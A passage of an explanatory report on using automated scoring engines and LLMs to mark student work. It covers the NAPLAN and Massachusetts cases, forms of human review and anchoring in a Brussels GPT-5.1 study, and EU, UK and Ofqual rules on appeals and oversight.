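Australia's research produced similar results, but the country rejected machine marking. NAPLAN, its national literacy and numeracy test, includes about 900,000 writing scripts a year, which took several months to mark. *NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, by Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, describes how the national assessment authority tried to shorten the marking time with a scoring engine called CRASE.

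In the first study, three groups of experienced markers independently scored 6,466 scripts on four tasks, and CRASE was trained on the most expert group's marks. On new scripts, the typical correlation between CRASE's totals and human totals was 0.85, compared with 0.86 between two human markers. CRASE met 115 of 120 limits, one for each combination of ten criteria, four tasks and three statistics.

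Its marks for the ten criteria were more closely related to one another than the human marks were. Lazendic and colleagues note that this barely affected the total scores. But teachers use the separate criteria to see what pupils need to work on, and marks that rise and fall together are less useful for that.

The New South Wales Teachers Federation commissioned a critique from Les Perelman, a writing specialist from MIT who had long argued that automated marking engines can't judge meaning and that writers can fool them. By early 2018, Australia's education ministers had decided not to use them for the writing test. Research had shown that machine and human marks agreed, but critics objected to the limits of what the machine could assess.

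Massachusetts adopted machine scoring, and in 2025 about 1,400 essays in its state tests received wrong scores, NBC10 Boston reported. A third-grade teacher in Lowell noticed while reading pupils' essays over the summer that some of the preliminary scores didn't fit. The testing contractor rescored the affected essays and the state corrected the results. The problem came to light because schools had both the essays and the scores, and because a teacher who knew the pupils' work chose to compare them.

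### What "a human checks it" can mean

A university that promises human review of machine marks could mean any of the following.

| Form of review | What the person does | Errors that can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-marking | Marks every piece without seeing the machine's mark | Errors that the person and the machine share |
| Sampling | Marks a random selection | Rare faults outside the selection |
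| Review of uncertain cases | Marks the pieces that software flags | Errors the machine makes consistently |
| Approving a displayed mark | Sees each piece with the machine's mark and accepts or changes it | Errors the person accepts because the machine suggested them |

Full re-marking, in which a person marks every piece as well as the machine, gives the most protection. *Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to combine the marks. In the first, the person's mark counts and the machine's is only a check. If the two marks are far apart, a second person marks the piece. In the second, the final mark is the average of the two, again with extra markers if the gap is large. Both methods save time only where two people would otherwise have marked each piece.

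**Sampling** takes much less work and is good for finding common faults, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose a fault affects ten scripts out of 1,000, and people re-mark a random 100. The chance that they see none of the ten is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they find one, they still have to work out which other scripts have the same fault. Reading more scripts from the same question or group of students would help only if they can guess the cause.

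**Review of uncertain cases** depends on how the software measures uncertainty. Texas trained a model to predict when its scoring software would disagree with human markers, which requires thousands of human scores. A university using a general chatbot doesn't have these, but it can have the chatbot mark each answer several times and check whether the marks vary. The SURE study (2026) scored each answer 20 times and sent those with unstable scores to people.

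Having a model mark the same answer repeatedly can only reveal errors that vary between attempts. Suppose people review only the answers whose marks vary a lot. If an answer deserves 2 marks and the model gives it 4 on 19 of 20 attempts, the mark looks stable and nobody reviews it. Another answer deserves 3 marks and gets 3 twelve times and 4 eight times, so it goes to a person even though the model's usual mark was right.

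Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, tried a smaller version of this in two undergraduate courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. GPT-5.1 marked each handwritten answer five times. The researchers calculated the variance of the five marks, the gap between the highest and lowest, and how far any one mark was from the average. They found no threshold that reliably separated harmless variation from real errors, so a person checked every mark.

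### Does a displayed mark sway the marker?

In the Brussels courses, the reviewer saw the student's answer, the model's five marks, its reasoning and a provisional mark, then accepted or changed that mark. This form of review is probably the most tempting for a busy department, because it is faster than marking from scratch and a person still takes responsibility.

Six experienced markers graded sets of 30 answers with and without the model's help. They took 23% less time on average with it (95% confidence interval 1% to 41%), though the paper's introduction gives the saving as 16%.

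The risk is anchoring, in which people's judgments stay too close to a number they have already seen, and the researchers found signs of it. People marking unaided typically differed from GPT-5.1 by one mark out of ten, about as much as they differed from each other. When they could see GPT-5.1's mark, the typical difference was smaller, but the average difference hardly changed because about 3% of answers still had large gaps.

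The markers may have been right to change their marks, because the model's reasoning may have helped them notice a missing step. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish this from anchoring on the machine's mark. In a better experiment, researchers would secretly raise the machine's mark for an answer by two for some markers and lower it by two for others. If the final marks followed the altered ones, anchoring would be the cause.

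Anchoring also weakens the study's evidence on agreement, because a marker who has read the model's mark isn't an independent check on it. On one question, the two markers reached a QWK of 0.82 with each other when they worked unaided, and 0.90 with GPT-5.1 when they could see its mark. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

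The effect could matter a great deal on essays. The models that marked psychology assignments from three English universities scored Firsts about 12 marks too low on average. Suppose a lecturer would have given an essay 72 but sees that the model gave it 60. If the lecturer moves only a third of the way towards the model's mark, the essay gets 68 and the student loses the First, even though the record would show that a person checked the mark.

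Which mark is displayed also matters. In Brussels, the displayed mark was the highest of the five, to protect students from an accidentally low one. If a model's marks for an answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of five will be about 0.6 marks above their average. That makes little difference in tests worth at most one point out of 20 for the whole course, but a final exam would need a more neutral choice.

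Texas avoids anchoring by hiding the engine's score from its human readers. A department could do the same by having lecturers enter their own mark before they see the machine's. They would save little time on essays marked this way, but a large gap between the two marks would be informative because the lecturer's mark was independent of the machine's.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk at every level of education. It exempts some supporting roles, and its introductory text gives the example of software that checks marks a teacher has already given and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern. A system that marks first and has a teacher approve the result doesn't fit that example. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override the output and stay aware of "automation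 bias", the tendency to rely on a machine too much.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay the start to December 2027 at the latest.

Data-protection law limits decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Failing a degree would probably count as a significant effect, but failing a weekly quiz would not. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more of these decisions than the EU does but keeps safeguards for the people affected. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person has meaningful involvement in it.

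Having a lecturer approve 200 machine marks in an hour may not be enough human review. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an automated credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. The case did not concern exams, but a student could make the same argument about a machine mark that staff almost never change.

Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, told all exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules (Ofqual, 2024), and it repeated this in January 2026. One reason is its definition of an assessor, which Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Better results alone can't make a model compliant, because it still wouldn't be a person. Ofqual's other reasons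 are the risks of bias, inaccuracy and unexplained marks, so better results could persuade it to change the rule.

The ban doesn't cover software that applies a marking scheme fully set out by human experts, which Ofqual distinguishes from AI. The ban also doesn't settle how much a person must do when an AI is involved, which Williamson calls a key regulatory question. Ofqual doesn't regulate university degrees, so universities have to set their own rules within the general law.

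American testing programmes usually follow the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three professional associations published in 2014, although the standards are not law. Among the passages that Wood and colleagues quote, Standard 4.19 is the hardest for a general LLM to meet. It says that developers who use an algorithm to score complex answers should document what characterises each score level and the theoretical and empirical basis for using the algorithm. Cambium can at least list the features its engine measures. A department using a chatbot can supply its rubric and test results, but it cannot explain how the model gets from an essay to a mark.

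| | Evidence | Explanation | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers must manage risks and document accuracy | People can ask what part the system played in a decision that significantly harms them | Complaint to a national authority |
| GDPR, solely automated decisions | No set test of marking accuracy | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Human intervention and the right to contest, in most permitted cases |
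| Ofqual | Assessors must apply the criteria accurately and consistently | Ofqual expects to understand how marks arise | Review of marking, then appeal |
| Testing standards (2014) | Consistency and accuracy, including for relevant groups of test takers | Basis for the scores at each level | No legal right |

None of these rules sets a minimum level of agreement with human markers, so a system can have all the required documents and still mark a particular course badly. Only tests on that course's work would show this.

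### Appealing against a machine's mark

Exam boards designed their appeals for human markers. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs the present system of human reviews would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker.

It is hard to decide what a review should consist of. Running the same model again doesn't check the mark, because a stable model will repeat it and an unstable one may change it by chance. A fresh mark from a person is a real review, but it also changes the standard. If the model marks too close to the middle of the scale, students with excellent essays will usually gain from a human re-mark and students with weak ones will usually lose. The final results would then depend partly on which students knew enough, or were confident enough, to appeal.

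Individual appeals also can't repair an error that affects a whole group. At the University of Westminster, if neither the moderator nor a third marker can confirm a marker's marks, someone must re-mark all that marker's work. If a model marked 1,000 scripts, the same rule would require people to re-mark them all, perhaps a week before results day. A university that uses machine marking needs enough markers in reserve for this, but Williamson warns that people may lose their expertise in assessment if they do less marking.

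The other difficulty is explaining the mark. Bauckham also told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) argues that trust in qualifications breaks down if explanations are unreliable or unavailable. A model can easily write an explanation, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached the mark.

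Some philosophers consider this a double standard. Williamson describes an argument by Zerilli and others (2019) that people's decisions are not much more transparent than an AI's. An examiner who explains a mark of 58 may also be rationalising a first impression. Maclure (2021) replies that this compares a machine with one isolated person, while people make important decisions within institutions that exist partly to correct individual failings. An examiner trains on shared scripts, works under supervision and has to defend the mark to colleagues.

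Maclure's reply is convincing about exam boards, but less so about university essays that only one lecturer reads and marks. A machine also has the advantage that staff can test it with an edited version of the disputed essay, which they can't do with an examiner who remembers the original. Neither side mentions this in Williamson's account.

Most universities don't let students challenge academic judgment. That rule makes sense when an academic has read the work and reached a view. But if a model produced the mark and a lecturer clicked "accept", a student could reasonably ask whether anyone exercised academic judgment. A university that wants to keep the rule should be able to show that a person read the essay and could have given it a different mark.

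### Workload, speed and trust

The first argument for machine marking is the workload. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, gives the example of a lecturer with 50 economics essays of 1,500 words each. Reading each essay once and giving 200 words of feedback on it means reading 75,000 words and writing 10,000 for a single assignment. Students also have to wait for their marks, and feedback is little use if it arrives after the next essay is due. Bauckham, who has been cautious about AI elsewhere in education, says it could cut costs and increase accuracy in the qualifications system, according to FE Week.

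But students wrote 75,000 of Copeland's 85,000 words. If a person still reads every essay, the machine can save time only on writing feedback and deciding the mark. Writing is slower than reading, so the saving could still be worthwhile, but the largest savings come from not reading the essays, which removes the human check. The Brussels result doesn't show how much time a department would save on essays, because its markers were checking short mathematics answers against a detailed key.

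An LLM judge doesn't get tired after 40 scripts and can apply the same instructions to all 1,000. This consistency is valuable if the instructions produce good marks, but it makes the damage worse if they don't.

In focus groups for a Cambridge-led project on psychology assignments, staff and students said that having people do the marking was part of a "social contract" between them, the University of Cambridge reports. Many students thought AI marking would short-change them, while staff expected it to weaken trust and motivation and to erode their own professional judgement. The university doesn't say how many people took part, and students who volunteer for a project on AI marking may have stronger views than most.

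The groups also compared feedback from AI and from people. The AI's comments were originally three to eight times longer, but when the researchers made the lengths similar, staff and students found it hard to tell them apart. Some liked the AI feedback less once they knew where it came from. Even when the wording is identical, only a lecturer's comment shows students that someone who knows the subject has read their work, so this reaction needn't be prejudice, although supporters of machine marking could call it that. A department that hides its use of AI would be relying on students' belief that a person had read their work.

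Singapore's education ministry has tried to save teachers time without letting AI decide grades. Its tool Markly drafts feedback on geography essays in secondary schools and junior colleges, and some secondary schools are piloting it in English, history and social studies. Teachers can edit or reject the suggestions before students see them, and remain responsible for what students receive.

*New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes an English class at Canberra Secondary School that was on its sixth draft of a social media post. The teacher, Ghazali Abdul Wahab, first marked three to five scripts in detail so that the AI tool, Markly, could imitate his style. He estimates that six rounds of feedback take three weeks with the tool and would take almost a whole term by hand. This is one enthusiastic teacher's estimate, and the ministry is still assessing the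 pilot. His student Chloe Loh said the AI sometimes uses complicated terms, while he knows her weak spots and explains them in a way she understands.

Markly can also give grades, but Ghazali leaves that feature off because he wants students to concentrate on improving their drafts. He grades the finished work without AI.
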